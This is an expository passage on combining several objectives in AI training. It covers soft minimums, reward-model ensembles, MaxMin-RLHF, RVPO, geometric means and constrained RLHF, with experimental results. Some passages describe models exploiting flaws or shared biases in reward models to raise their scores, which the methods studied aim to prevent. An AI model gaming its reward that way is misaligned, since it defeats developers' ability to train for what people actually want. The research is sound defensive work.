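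*The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2010) shows how hard it is to find a position between two extremes. One is the "tyranny of aggregation", where tiny gains to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off. The other is the "tyranny of non-aggregation", where a tiny gain to the worst-off justifies substantial sacrifices by any number of well-off people. Fleurbaey and Tungodden prove that anyone who rejects the first and accepts *replication invariance* must accept maximin, and therefore the second. Replication invariance requires that copying the whole population the same number of times never changes which outcome is better.

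A numerical example shows how rejecting one tyranny leads to the other. Suppose we think that a gain of 1 unit for one of the worst-off always outweighs a loss of 0.01 for each well-off person, however many there are. Start with one poor person and any number of rich people, and copy this population a million times. We then approve the following changes:

1. One poor person gains 1 unit and every rich person loses 0.01. We approve this 1,000 times, for a different poor person each time, and by the end every rich person has lost 10 units.
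2. The 1,000 poor people who gained share their gains equally with the rest of the million. Each poor person is then 0.001 better off than at the start.

If equalizing transfers never make things worse, the final state is better than the first. By replication invariance, the same holds in the original population, so a gain of 0.001 for one poor person justifies a loss of 10 for each rich person.

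No intermediate σ avoids both tyrannies. Suppose the worst-off person falls from 10 to 5, while each of many people at 100 gains 0.01. The table shows how many people must gain for an equally weighted aggregate to rise.

| Aggregator | σ | People who must gain 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | infinite | 500 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | about 7,000 |
| CES | 0.5 | about 100,000 |
| CES | 0.25 | about 23 million |
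| Minimum | 0 | no number is enough |

Lowering σ delays the tyranny of aggregation but doesn't remove it. The dilemma is most serious for a system that serves a large and growing population. It is less serious for a designer with a fixed list of ten objectives, because only a limited number of small gains could outweigh a large loss, and there is little reason to require that the ranking stay the same when the list is duplicated. The exchange rate between objectives still matters, however, if the agent can raise a few of them enormously.

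### Worst-case ensembles of reward models

In language-model training, developers have used the minimum mainly to guard against faulty reward models. A model trained against a single reward model may learn to exploit its mistakes. If several reward models score each answer and only the lowest score counts, the model can't benefit from a flaw in one of them unless all the others overrate the answer too.

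In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this with small models. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used a much larger reward model in place of people's true preferences. Because human annotators often disagree, they also ran a version with 25% of the training comparisons mislabelled. They then generated up to 12,500 answers to each question and selected the one the ensemble scored highest.

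With the mislabelled data, picking the answer with the highest mean score eventually lowered true quality as the number of answers grew, but picking the one with the highest minimum score did not. Ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 75% with the mislabelled data and 30% without it. When Coste and colleagues trained the model with PPO instead, using the minimum made it exploit errors less but didn't stop it entirely, so they also had to add a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced quality. They acknowledge that the minimum can reduce performance because it is so conservative.

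Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, explain the choice between the mean and the minimum with a single formula:

cautious reward = −β ln E(e^(−r/β))

Here r is the reward, E is the average over the ensemble, and β is a positive number. As β grows, the result approaches the mean, and as β falls to zero, it approaches the minimum. The minimum suits a designer who expects the reward model to be arbitrarily wrong in some direction, but it ignores everything except the lowest score. Suppose ten models score an answer and each gives it 1 or 0. The minimum is 0 whether one model gives 0 or nine do. With β = 0.5, the formula gives 0.75 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. Hahami and colleagues use this loss of information to explain earlier findings that the minimum can do worse than the mean when an ensemble is small or its members make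 similar mistakes.

More recent tests have been less favourable to the minimum than Coste and colleagues' experiment. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing by the minimum gave a correct answer to 13 problems, and choosing by the mean gave a correct answer to 12. The test could hardly have shown a large difference, because the model that wrote the answers was weak and only 41% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. Selecting among 32 answers also puts much less pressure on a reward model than selecting among 12,500, as Coste and colleagues did.

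No aggregator can correct a mistake that every judge makes. If all five judges score long answers 2 points too high, their minimum is also 2 points too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error, since the same scores would result if long answers really were better. In another of their experiments, four judges reduced error only about as much as 1.5 independent ones would have. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a similar result for averages. If the reward models are unbiased, training on a larger ensemble brings the model closer to the best achievable one, but if they share a bias, the model converges to one trained on the bias.

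One way to make mistakes less similar is to train each member on different data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues do this in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026). They split a set of human preferences into equal parts and train one language model on each, without separate reward models. In the exact version of their method, they adjust the models to a common scale and make the probability of each answer proportional to the lowest probability any model gives it, so an answer is likely only if every model gives it a high probability.

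Barla and colleagues compared a word-by-word approximation of their method with standard training on the same preferences. The standard method's results improved for a few passes through the data and then got much worse, while the new method's results improved and stayed steady. Judges preferred the new method's answers to the original model's in 76.1% of comparisons for a Llama model and 87.2% for a Mistral model. The better of two other methods designed for the same problem reached 70.7% and 82.8%.

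The best results needed only three members for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. In two of the models, adding more members made results worse because each member had less data to learn from. Barla and colleagues' theory also supports using the smallest ensemble that is reliably cautious. The worse results are partly a case of the noise problem, since a larger ensemble here means more readings with a larger error in each.

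### Groups with different preferences

Developers have also applied the minimum to groups of people. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that training on averaged preferences systematically neglects minority groups, and that the objective itself is the cause. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed maximizing the average reward of the worst-served group instead. Their method sorts annotators into groups by their choices and learns a reward model for each group. At every training step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that reward.

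In a small test, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A model trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the MaxMin model wrote reviews that were both positive and short. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model with two simulated groups, measuring how often each group preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. The MaxMin model won 57.5% of comparisons for the first group and 60.0% for the second. A single-reward model, trained with ten annotators from the first group for every one from the second, won 55.1% for the first group and 45.1% for the second.

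That comparison probably overstates the benefit of the minimum. The two groups seem to have been equally large when Chakraborty and colleagues learned the separate reward models, so a fairer baseline is a single reward learned from an even split, which had win rates of 56.0% for the first group and 52.0% for the second. The minimum still raised the second group's win rate by 8 points without lowering the first's. Since there were only 50 test questions, small differences mean little.

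The minimum is also hard to adjust, because changing a nonlinear aggregator normally means retraining. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe a method that replaces the nonlinear problem with a series of weighted sums. They also describe building a small portfolio of policies that includes a near-optimal one for each aggregator in a wide range. People can then compare what the policies do before choosing an aggregator.

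When the worst-served group is also small, its reward model has the least data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) varied the minority's share of the annotators in an experiment with film reviews. A MaxMin model given the true rewards scored 0.81 for the minority. With learned rewards, the score was 0.67 when the minority made up 20% of annotators and 0.59 when it made up 1%. The minimum gave the minority priority in each case, but the learned rewards were an inaccurate estimate of what the minority wanted.

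The method must also identify the worst-served group correctly. Mukherjee and colleagues derive how much data is sufficient for this. The amount grows roughly with the inverse fourth power of the gap between that group and the next, so halving the gap multiplies it by about 16. They measure the gap by comparing how varied a model's answers would be if it were trained for each group alone.

Their remedy uses everyone's data to learn what the groups have in common, and each group's own data to learn only how it differs. With a 1% minority, this raised the minority's score on film reviews from 0.59 to 0.69. On mathematics problems, where the minority wanted detailed explanations and the majority wanted short ones, it raised the score from 0.24 to 0.31 with a 1% minority and from 0.14 to 0.29 with a 5% minority. But with a 20% minority, the score was 0.27, compared with 0.30 for separate reward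 models. A minority that large probably had enough data of its own, and the majority's data distorted the estimate more than it improved it.

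## Geometric means and soft minimums in practice

A model trained on a weighted sum can trade accuracy for tidy formatting, while under a minimum, a single noisy or stuck score can determine the combined score. Researchers have therefore tried aggregators in between, such as the soft minimum and the geometric mean. The soft minimum is a smooth function between the mean and the minimum that gives low scores more weight, and the geometric mean is a Cobb-Douglas aggregator.

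### How RVPO combines rewards

GDPO puts each reward on a common scale within a group of answers and then averages the results. Montero and colleagues, who work at Apple, keep the first step and replace the average with a soft minimum. If an answer has M normalized rewards, Z₁ to Z_M, its advantage under their method, RVPO, is

advantage = −(1/k) · ln((e^(−kZ₁) + … + e^(−kZ_M))/M)

where k is a positive constant. This is the formula that the last section gave for an ensemble of reward models, with 1/β in place of k. It approaches the mean, and so GDPO, as k falls to zero, and the lowest reward as k grows.

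If one reward is D units below another, a small gain in the lower one is worth e^(kD) times as much as the same gain in the higher one. The exchange rate depends on the difference between the two rewards, whereas under CES it depends on their ratio. Using the difference suits normalized rewards, which are often negative.

In the earlier example, an answer two standard deviations below its group's mean on format and two above on length has an advantage of 0 under GDPO. Under RVPO, its advantage is −0.87 at k = 0.5, where one unit of format is worth 7.4 units of length, and −1.65 at k = 2, where one unit of format is worth 2,981 units of length. Yuan and colleagues call it "profile aliasing" when a fixed rule gives different sets of rewards the same total. A soft minimum also produces ties, but between different sets of rewards than GDPO does. At k = 2, the example answer ties with one that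 scores −1.65 on both rewards.

For small k there is a simple approximation. Write each reward as the answer's mean plus a deviation d. Then e^(−kd) is close to 1 − kd + k²d²/2. The deviations average zero, so the average of these terms is 1 plus k²/2 times the variance of the rewards. Since ln(1 + y) is close to y when y is small,

advantage ≈ mean − (k/2) · variance

The uneven answer has a variance of 4. At k = 0.5, the approximation gives −1, close to the exact −0.87. At k = 2, it gives −4, which is lower than either reward. Montero and colleagues also tested subtracting a multiple of the variance directly, but this too can give a value lower than either reward when the rewards are far apart.

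If we replace each reward Z with e^Z, which is always positive, the soft-minimum advantage is also the logarithm of a power mean of order −k. Between these exponentiated rewards, ρ is therefore −k and σ is 1/(1 + k), which is 0.67 at k = 0.5 and 0.33 at k = 2. GDPO is the case k = 0, so its σ is 1 between the exponentiated rewards, although it is infinite between the normalized rewards themselves.

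As with CES when σ is below 1, the lowest reward caps the advantage, which can't exceed that reward by more than ln(M)/k however high the others are. This margin is 0.35 with two rewards and k = 2, but 5.7 with 17 rewards and k = 0.5. With many criteria and a low k, the cap therefore does little to stop an optimizer from sacrificing one of them.

Normalization also affects which objectives the soft minimum protects. Suppose a model writes 16 answers, of which one passes a hard criterion and 15 pass an easy one. The table shows the advantages at k = 2.

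| Answer | Hard criterion | Easy criterion | Mean | Soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both | 3.75 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| Fails only the hard one | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Fails both | −0.25 | −3.75 | −2.00 | −3.40 |

The soft minimum rewards a rare success on the hard criterion less than the mean does, and penalizes a rare failure on the easy criterion more. It responds to the criterion on which an answer falls furthest below its group, which may not be the one the model is worst at. It may therefore do more to preserve a model's strengths than to improve its weaknesses.

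### Tests on medical questions

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 20,000 medical prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric of 5 to 17 criteria, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether an answer met each one. In the RVPO runs, k rose steadily from 0.5 to 2 over 300 training steps. Every 50 steps, they tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with separate rubrics.

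The table gives averages over five runs with different random seeds. "Best" is the highest of each run's six scores and "final" is the score at step 300.

| Training reward | 7B best | 7B final | 14B best | 14B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of normalized rewards (GDPO) | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Weighted sum of raw scores (GRPO) | 0.213 | 0.035 | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| One overall score from the judge (GRPO) | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |
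| Mean minus variance | 0.215 | 0.160 | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| Soft minimum (RVPO) | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |
| Minimum | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |

RVPO's main benefit is that scores fall less toward the end of training. At 14 billion parameters, its lead over GDPO is 0.175 at the end but only 0.047 at the best checkpoints, so a developer who could tell when to stop would gain much less from switching to RVPO. The minimum and the single overall score come within about 0.012 of RVPO's best result, which is less than the standard deviation of RVPO's own runs (0.017). At 7 billion parameters, subtracting the variance works as well as the soft minimum, and so does asking the judge for one overall score, at least by the end of training. At 3 billion, RVPO's best score is almost the same as GDPO's (0.180 versus 0.178), but its final score is higher (0.154 versus 0.111).

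The results are sensitive to k. A run where k rose from 1 to 2, instead of from 0.5 to 2, ended at zero. Montero and colleagues chose the schedule by comparing single runs of the 7-billion-parameter model on HealthBench itself rather than on a separate tuning set. The chosen run ended at 0.204, but the average over five seeds was 0.152, so luck probably influenced the choice. The results for 14 billion parameters are more convincing because Montero and colleagues reused the schedule without further tuning.

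A weighted mean may do as well. The rubrics label some criteria as essential and others as optional, with weights such as 1 and 0.3. These weights had no effect in the GDPO and RVPO runs in the table, because Montero and colleagues applied them before normalization, which cancels them. When they applied the weights after normalization, GDPO scored 0.213 at both its best checkpoint and the end. RVPO without this change scored 0.230 at its best checkpoint and 0.204 at the end. These were single runs, but they suggest that GDPO fell short partly because it treated optional criteria as equal to essential ones.

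On other tasks the aggregator made little difference to final accuracy. When the team trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and one for format, RVPO learned the format faster. But in the final test, both RVPO and GDPO averaged 71.9% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and with the 3-billion-parameter model RVPO scored 80.4% and GDPO 80.7%. This may be because there were only two rewards, which left fewer objectives that GDPO could neglect. Single runs on 198 difficult science questions also gave broadly similar results for all the methods.

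### A criterion with random labels

A soft minimum should be less vulnerable than a hard one to a faulty score. Montero and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping the pass-or-fail labels for the criterion on which the 3-billion-parameter model was consistently weakest. At a flip rate of one half, the labels carry no information. The table shows the criterion's weight in the advantage, where 1 is an equal share.

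| Labels | Soft minimum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| A quarter flipped | 1.12 | 1.70 |
| Half flipped | 1.19 | 2.10 |
| A quarter of passes changed to fails | 1.06 | 1.17 |

Under the minimum, random labels more than doubled the criterion's influence. About half the answers fail a random criterion regardless of quality, so it often gives an otherwise good answer its lowest reward. The soft minimum limited the extra weight to 19%, though GDPO would have added none. None of these rules can detect that a criterion is unreliable. A designer who already knows this can multiply the criterion's normalized reward by 0.2, which reduces its share to 0.83 under the soft minimum and 0.30 under the minimum.

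The first row supports the earlier worry about normalization, because even with accurate labels the weakest criterion got almost exactly an equal share under the soft minimum.

The faulty labels had no detectable effect on HealthBench scores under any of the rules. But the test was fairly mild, because the errors were independent across answers. A judge with a consistent bias, such as always passing long answers, would give the model something to exploit.

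### Bottles, boxes and doors

An earlier test used much simpler agents. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, proposed a function called SFELLA, short for "split-function exp-log loss aversion". It transforms the agent's estimate of the total future reward on each objective, x, and adds up the results:

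- ln(x + 1) if x is above zero
- 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

When every x is negative, SFELLA ranks options exactly as a soft minimum with k = 1 does, because both depend only on the sum of the terms e^(−x). When every x is positive, it ranks them by the product of the terms x + 1, which is Cobb-Douglas with the zero moved to −1. As a loss on one objective grows, the gain needed to offset it on the other grows much faster. Starting from zero on both, a loss of 1 requires a gain of 4.6, a loss of 2 requires 594, and a loss of 3 requires about 194 million.

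In the main test, an agent on a small grid has to deliver two bottles. It can carry both at once, but then it has a 10% chance of dropping one on the way. A "performance" reward favors speed, and an "alignment" reward penalizes side effects. In one version, dropped bottles break, and in the other the agent can pick them up again. Two other grids test whether the agent closes doors behind it and whether it avoids pushing a box into a corner where it can't be retrieved, as in the game Sokoban.

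Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with a plain sum and with a method that puts the alignment reward first until that reward reaches a threshold. The table shows average scores over 5,000 episodes of learning. The last row is from a separate test in which they multiplied the alignment reward by 100.

| Agent | Breakable bottles | Unbreakable bottles | Doors | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold method | 1.81 | 27.09 | 3.87 | 10.76 |
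| SFELLA | 6.54 | 27.99 | 4.38 | −10.29 |
| Plain sum | 1.48 | 28.76 | −0.47 | −14.97 |
| Plain sum, alignment × 100 | 6.05 | 27.42 | 3.95 | 10.86 |

In the abstract, Smith and colleagues claim only that SFELLA learns faster than the threshold method with breakable bottles, but in the text they say that it performed best during learning across a wider range of settings than any other agent. They also varied the size of each reward, which gave 36 settings. SFELLA was significantly better than the threshold method in 19 of them and significantly worse in 8, including 5 of the 9 Sokoban settings. After learning, the best of the new functions and the threshold method scored almost the same.

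A plain sum with a heavy weight on alignment does nearly as well as SFELLA on three grids and far better in Sokoban, as the last row of the table shows. This is unsurprising because the score is also a weighted sum, in which one unit of alignment counts for 10 to 50 units of performance. A nonlinear function can help an agent that doesn't know these weights, but SFELLA also needs tuning. In Sokoban it scored 10.92 after Smith and colleagues made the alignment reward ten times larger. In a soft minimum, multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as multiplying k by that constant, so the agent's caution depends on the units of the rewards.

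Results also depend on when the agent applies the function. When Smith and colleagues applied SFELLA to each step's reward instead of to the estimated totals, it lost its advantage in the breakable bottles task and did much worse than the threshold method in the doors task. Applied at each step, SFELLA reacts much more strongly to an occasional large penalty than to many small ones that add up to the same amount.

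Smith and colleagues suspected that SFELLA learned faster because it responds to every small change, whereas a threshold method ignores some. To test this, they rounded the alignment values before transforming them. With breakable bottles, the score was 6.61 when they rounded to the nearest 0.01, 4.08 to the nearest whole number, and 1.39 to the nearest 100. This supports their explanation, although the coarsest rounding probably removes most of the alignment information as well as the smoothness.

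### Geometric means in molecule design

Drug designers often start with a molecule that has some good properties and some poor ones, and they want to improve the poor ones without spoiling the rest. In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained language models to suggest such changes, using software to estimate properties such as toxicity and the ability to enter the brain.

They convert each property into a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A property that needs improvement scores one half when it reaches its target, and a property that should stay the same scores well only if it stays within a tolerance band. They combine the scores with a geometric mean for GRPO, but use a soft minimum with k = 1 for GDPO because a geometric mean can't handle negative rewards.

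The geometric mean penalizes a neglected property much more than the arithmetic mean does. Suppose the curve's steepness is 5 divided by the required improvement, and the model makes no progress on one of four properties. That property scores 0.007. If the other three each score 1, the arithmetic mean is 0.75 and the geometric mean is 0.29.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on five types of task. A molecule succeeds if every poor property improves by the required margin and the others stay within their bands. Similarity measures how closely its structure matches the original's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

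| Training | Success | Strict success | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.7% | 14.4% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 11.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO, geometric mean | 39.7% | 17.1% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, geometric mean, S-shaped scores | 48.9% | 25.1% | 0.59 |
| GDPO, arithmetic mean | 9.5% | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| GDPO, soft minimum | 37.3% | 15.6% | 0.57 |
| GDPO, soft minimum, S-shaped scores | 47.0% | 25.0% | 0.59 |

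Changing the aggregator made a bigger difference here than in the medical experiments. Training with an arithmetic mean made the model worse, while training with either alternative made it better. Differences in scale can't fully explain this, because the arithmetic mean did even worse under GDPO, which normalizes each reward.

Gao and colleagues attribute the failure of the arithmetic mean to the shape of the frontier, which they say usually drives a weighted sum to a corner. This would be true of a frontier that bends inwards, but they don't measure its shape. They also never combine the arithmetic mean with the S-shaped scores. Those scores level off once a property is well past its target, so they would stop a model from offsetting a failure on one property with an enormous gain on another. A sum of better-designed scores might therefore provide some of the benefit attributed to the geometric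 mean in the table.

### Why a geometric mean needs a floor

Every objective is essential under a geometric mean, because a zero on any one of them makes the whole reward zero. As with a minimum, this can stop a model from learning. If every answer in a GRPO group has a zero on some objective, all the answers get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that group. Gao and colleagues avoid this by using an S-shaped curve, which approaches zero without reaching it.

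*OneTrans-GSR* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for ByteDance that chooses which products, videos and advertisements to show a shopper, and in what order. During training, the model proposes 32 lists for each request, and reward models score each list for clicks, orders, sales value and the chance that the shopper buys again within 14 days. The team rescales each objective so that the worst of the 32 lists scores 0 and the best scores 1, then takes a weighted geometric mean. Because the rescaling produces zeros, the team had to handle them explicitly.

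This rescaling produces zeros by design, so the list with the fewest expected clicks would get a total of zero even if it were the best on everything else. If all 32 lists had the same expected repurchase rate, they would all score zero on that objective, and the model would learn nothing from how the lists differ on the other three. Cheng and colleagues therefore replace any score below 0.0001 with 0.0001. An objective that is the same for every list then multiplies all the totals by the same constant, so their order stays the same.

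The total is sensitive to the size of the floor. With four equal weights, a score of 0.0001 multiplies the total by 0.1, so a list that is worst on one objective and best on the other three gets 0.1 instead of 0. Raising the lowest score from 0.0001 to 0.01, which is 1% of the range, more than triples the total, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 19%. If the reward models can't reliably tell the worst list from the second worst, the geometric mean magnifies their errors. A higher floor reduces this problem, but it also reduces the penalty for neglecting an objective. With a floor of 0.01, the list in the example would get 0.32.

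### What the methods gave up

In Gao and colleagues' molecule design experiments, the better aggregators led to almost no measured losses. The model trained on an arithmetic mean was worse than the starting model on success, strict success, similarity and average improvement, so replacing that mean improved all four. The only measured loss came later, when adding the S-shaped scores under GRPO raised the success rate but lowered the average relative improvement from 108 to 96. Two of the five tasks account for nearly all of that average, so it is a poor guide to typical molecules.

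For Smith and colleagues' agents, the effect of caution on the score depended on whether the damage was reversible. SFELLA scored 0.77 lower than the plain sum when the agent could pick up dropped bottles, and 5.06 higher when the bottles broke.

On the medical questions, Montero and colleagues found that GDPO produced well-written but incomplete answers. At 7 billion parameters, its best checkpoints averaged 43.1% on communication quality and 12.3% on completeness. In single runs, RVPO did better on completeness, accuracy and awareness of context, and somewhat worse on communication and following instructions. A patient would probably accept that trade, but we can't confirm this from HealthBench's overall score, because there too a high score on one quality can offset a low score on another.

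The clearest trade is in the shopping system. The table shows how much each method raised the reward models' scores compared with the lists shown by the company's older system.

| Training | Clicks | Orders | Value of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 7.7% | 31.3% | 28.7% |
| GDPO | 14.9% | 25.2% | 10.5% |
| GRPO | 7.5% | 26.1% | 20.6% |

The geometric mean produced larger gains in orders and sales than GDPO, but only about half the gain in clicks. Its smallest gain was also lower than GDPO's, so it didn't lift the weakest objective here. This may be partly because it compares each list with the other 31 rather than with the older system, though the weights also matter.

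Cheng and colleagues caution that the results vary too much from day to day to establish a statistically significant ranking. The reward models' scores also predict shoppers' behavior imperfectly. A version trained with one reward model had a higher predicted gain in sales than one trained with three (33.7% against 28.7%), but in a live test it raised sales per user by less (1.41% against 2.63%). The team didn't compare the geometric mean with GDPO in a live test.

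## Floors, thresholds and set points

People often insist on a certain amount of something but freely trade anything beyond that. A *floor* represents this preference: no gain elsewhere makes up for a shortfall below it, as when objectives are combined by taking their minimum, but above it the objectives trade off as they do in a sum.

### How a floor changes the plan

Suppose the relief agency again has a budget of 100. A day of food costs 1, and a new well has cut the price of a day of water to 0.01. An agency that maximizes the sum buys 10,000 days of water and no food. If it must hold at least 20 days of food, it buys exactly 20 and spends the other 80 on 8,000 days of water. If the true aggregator is Cobb-Douglas, this plan scores √(8,000 × 20) = 400, which is 80% of the maximum of 500, while the plan without the floor scores 0.

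The table shows the same calculation for other floors and other true aggregators.

| Floor on food | Days of water | Truth is a weighted sum | Truth is Cobb-Douglas | Truth is the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 9,900 | 99% | 19.9% | 1% |
| 20 | 8,000 | 80.2% | 80% | 20.2% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 50.5% | 100% | 50.5% |
| 80 | 2,000 | 20.8% | 80% | 80.8% |
| 99 | 100 | 2% | 19.9% | 100% |

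A floor corrects for a wrong aggregator only if it is set near the level that would be optimal under the true aggregator. The optimizer provides no more than the floor requires, so whoever sets the floor in effect decides how much food the camp gets.

The right level for the floor also changes as the optimizer gets stronger. With a budget of 10,000, the Cobb-Douglas plan includes 5,000 days of food, but the agency with the old floor still buys only 20 days and achieves 8.9% of the attainable value. Freezing omitted objectives at their starting levels has the same weakness.

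### Stone-Geary utility

Economists have a smooth version of the floor, named after Richard Stone and Roy Geary. With equal weights and a floor of 20 on food, it is

U = √(x₁ · (x₂ − 20))

where x₁ is water and x₂ is food. This is Cobb-Douglas with the zero for food moved up to the floor. The agency first buys the 20 days of food and then splits the remaining 80 equally, which gives it 60 days of food and 4,000 of water. If the truth is ordinary Cobb-Douglas, this plan achieves 98% of the attainable value.

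The agency stays well above the floor because moving the zero point there makes extra food very valuable near the floor, as with the water reserve in the first section. One more day of food is worth 100 days of water under the chosen plan, but it would be worth 7,900 days of water if the agency bought only 21 days of food.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, now depends on the levels. Some share of each objective's level lies above its floor, and with equal weights σ is the average of the two shares. Water has no floor, so its share is 1. Two thirds of the food lies above its floor, so σ is about 0.83. If both objectives had floors, σ would be close to 0 for a camp that could barely meet them both and close to 1 for a camp with plenty of food and water.

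Unlike the hard floor, this rule keeps working as the budget grows. The percentages below are shares of the attainable value under Cobb-Douglas.

| Budget | Food, sum with a floor | Value | Food, Stone-Geary | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 80% | 60 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 28% | 510 | 99.98% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 8.9% | 5,010 | over 99.99% |

With a budget below 20, however, no plan reaches the floor and the formula doesn't give a usable score.

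### Thresholds in order of priority

*Thresholded lexicographic ordering* does rank plans that miss the floor. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues tested rules of this family in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), using agents that had to complete a task without disturbing their surroundings too much. As Smith and colleagues describe the rule, the agent first maximizes its safety reward, counted only up to a threshold, then maximizes its task reward among the options that tie. With food in place of safety, water in place of the task and a threshold of 20, a plan with 20 days of food and no water beats one with 19 days of food and 10,000 of water. Among plans with at least 20 days of food, the agency picks the one with the most water, so it again ends with 20 days of food and 8,000 of water.

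The veto problem returns if the budget can't meet the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 120 days of food, but the budget can buy at most 100. The plan that comes closest has 100 days of food and no water, so the agency chooses it, even though it is worthless under both Cobb-Douglas and the minimum.

Smith and colleagues proposed SFELLA partly to avoid thresholds. They point out that designers may not know the right threshold in advance, and may not want to give an objective high priority below a threshold and none above it.

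Vamplew, Foale and colleagues also found that noisy estimates cause trouble for agents with nonlinear rules like this one. For example, the optimizer holds food exactly at the threshold, where a small error can change the ranking. If the agency measures its 20 days of food with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 day, half the readings will fall below 20. A plan that reads 19.9 then loses to one that reads 20, however much water the first one provides. Aiming for 22 days would keep about 98% of readings above the threshold, but the agency would have to give up 200 days of water.

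Learned averages can mislead such agents too. In *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) gave an agent three rewards and a utility equal to twice the first minus the product of the other two. One action yields (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and either result has a utility of 9. But the agent learns the average, (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of only 5, so it prefers a second action that always yields (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 7. At learning rates of 0.7 or below, the agent settled on the worse action in all but one of the trials.

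The same mistake can occur with a floor. An action that is equally likely to bring 0 or 40 days of food averages 20, so it meets the threshold even though the camp goes hungry half the time.

### Constrained training of language models

Developers usually add a floor to language-model training with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight λ that changes during training. At any moment, the model is maximizing a weighted sum, R₁ + λR₂, where R₂ is the reward with the floor. The algorithm raises λ while the average of R₂ is below the floor and lowers it, but never below zero, while the average is above the floor. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this as the standard approach.

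The camp example shows why the weight can't stay fixed. If the agency maximizes water + food + λ · food, the right value of λ is 99, because a day of food then counts for 100 days of water, which matches the prices. But at that value every split of the budget scores the same. Slightly below 99 the agency buys only water, and slightly above it only food, so no fixed weight reliably produces 20 days of food. An algorithm that keeps adjusting λ can swing between all water and all food. If it chooses all food a fifth of the time, the average is 20 days of food and 8,000 of water, but the plan in force when training stops may include no food or no water. The 2026 paper proposes a variant of the updates that provably makes the final policy converge, not just the average.

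In practice, developers also penalize the model for moving away from its original behaviour, which dampens the swings. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) derives how the best policy responds to λ under such a penalty. With one floor, the average constrained reward rises with λ at a rate equal to that reward's variance among the answers to a question, averaged over questions and divided by the strength of the penalty. A strong penalty therefore turns the jump into a gradual change.

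The paper tests this on about 74,000 training prompts, each with two candidate answers. Training maximizes a learned safety score while keeping the average helpfulness score at or above a floor of −0.6473. The starting policy scored −1.90 for safety and −0.8867 for helpfulness. Training raised safety to −1.60 and helpfulness to −0.6479, so helpfulness stopped almost exactly at its floor, as the food did. On 7,000 test prompts, helpfulness was slightly higher, at −0.6287. The floor applies only to the average over prompts, so individual answers can score below it.

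An earlier experiment compared floors with other kinds of limit. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking or informing. In place of human judgement, they used an average of other measures of the text's quality and diversity. When they trained on either reward alone, this average first rose and then fell. They took the turning points as thresholds and tried three rules:

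- *floors*: stay as close as possible to the original model while both rewards reach at least their thresholds
- *caps*: maximize a weighted sum of the rewards without letting either exceed its threshold
- *set points*: stay as close as possible to the original model while both rewards equal their thresholds

Training with floors or set points produced better text than training with fixed weights. Set points did slightly better than floors, possibly because the intent reward kept rising past its useful range under the floors. Caps did less well, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

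The results were sensitive to the thresholds. When Moskovitz and colleagues set them 10% too low, the text improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower quality. When they set them 10% too high, closeness to the original model had no influence on training, which pushed both rewards past the point where they were useful. This is a milder form of the veto, since a floor set too high overrode the objective it was meant to limit.

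Finding good thresholds took ten training runs and repeated access to the measure of true quality. Because the rewards were correlated, the best pair of thresholds also differed from those found for each reward separately. The team later found thresholds in a single run by adjusting them during training, but this method also required checking true quality, and it only had to search a small range for two rewards.

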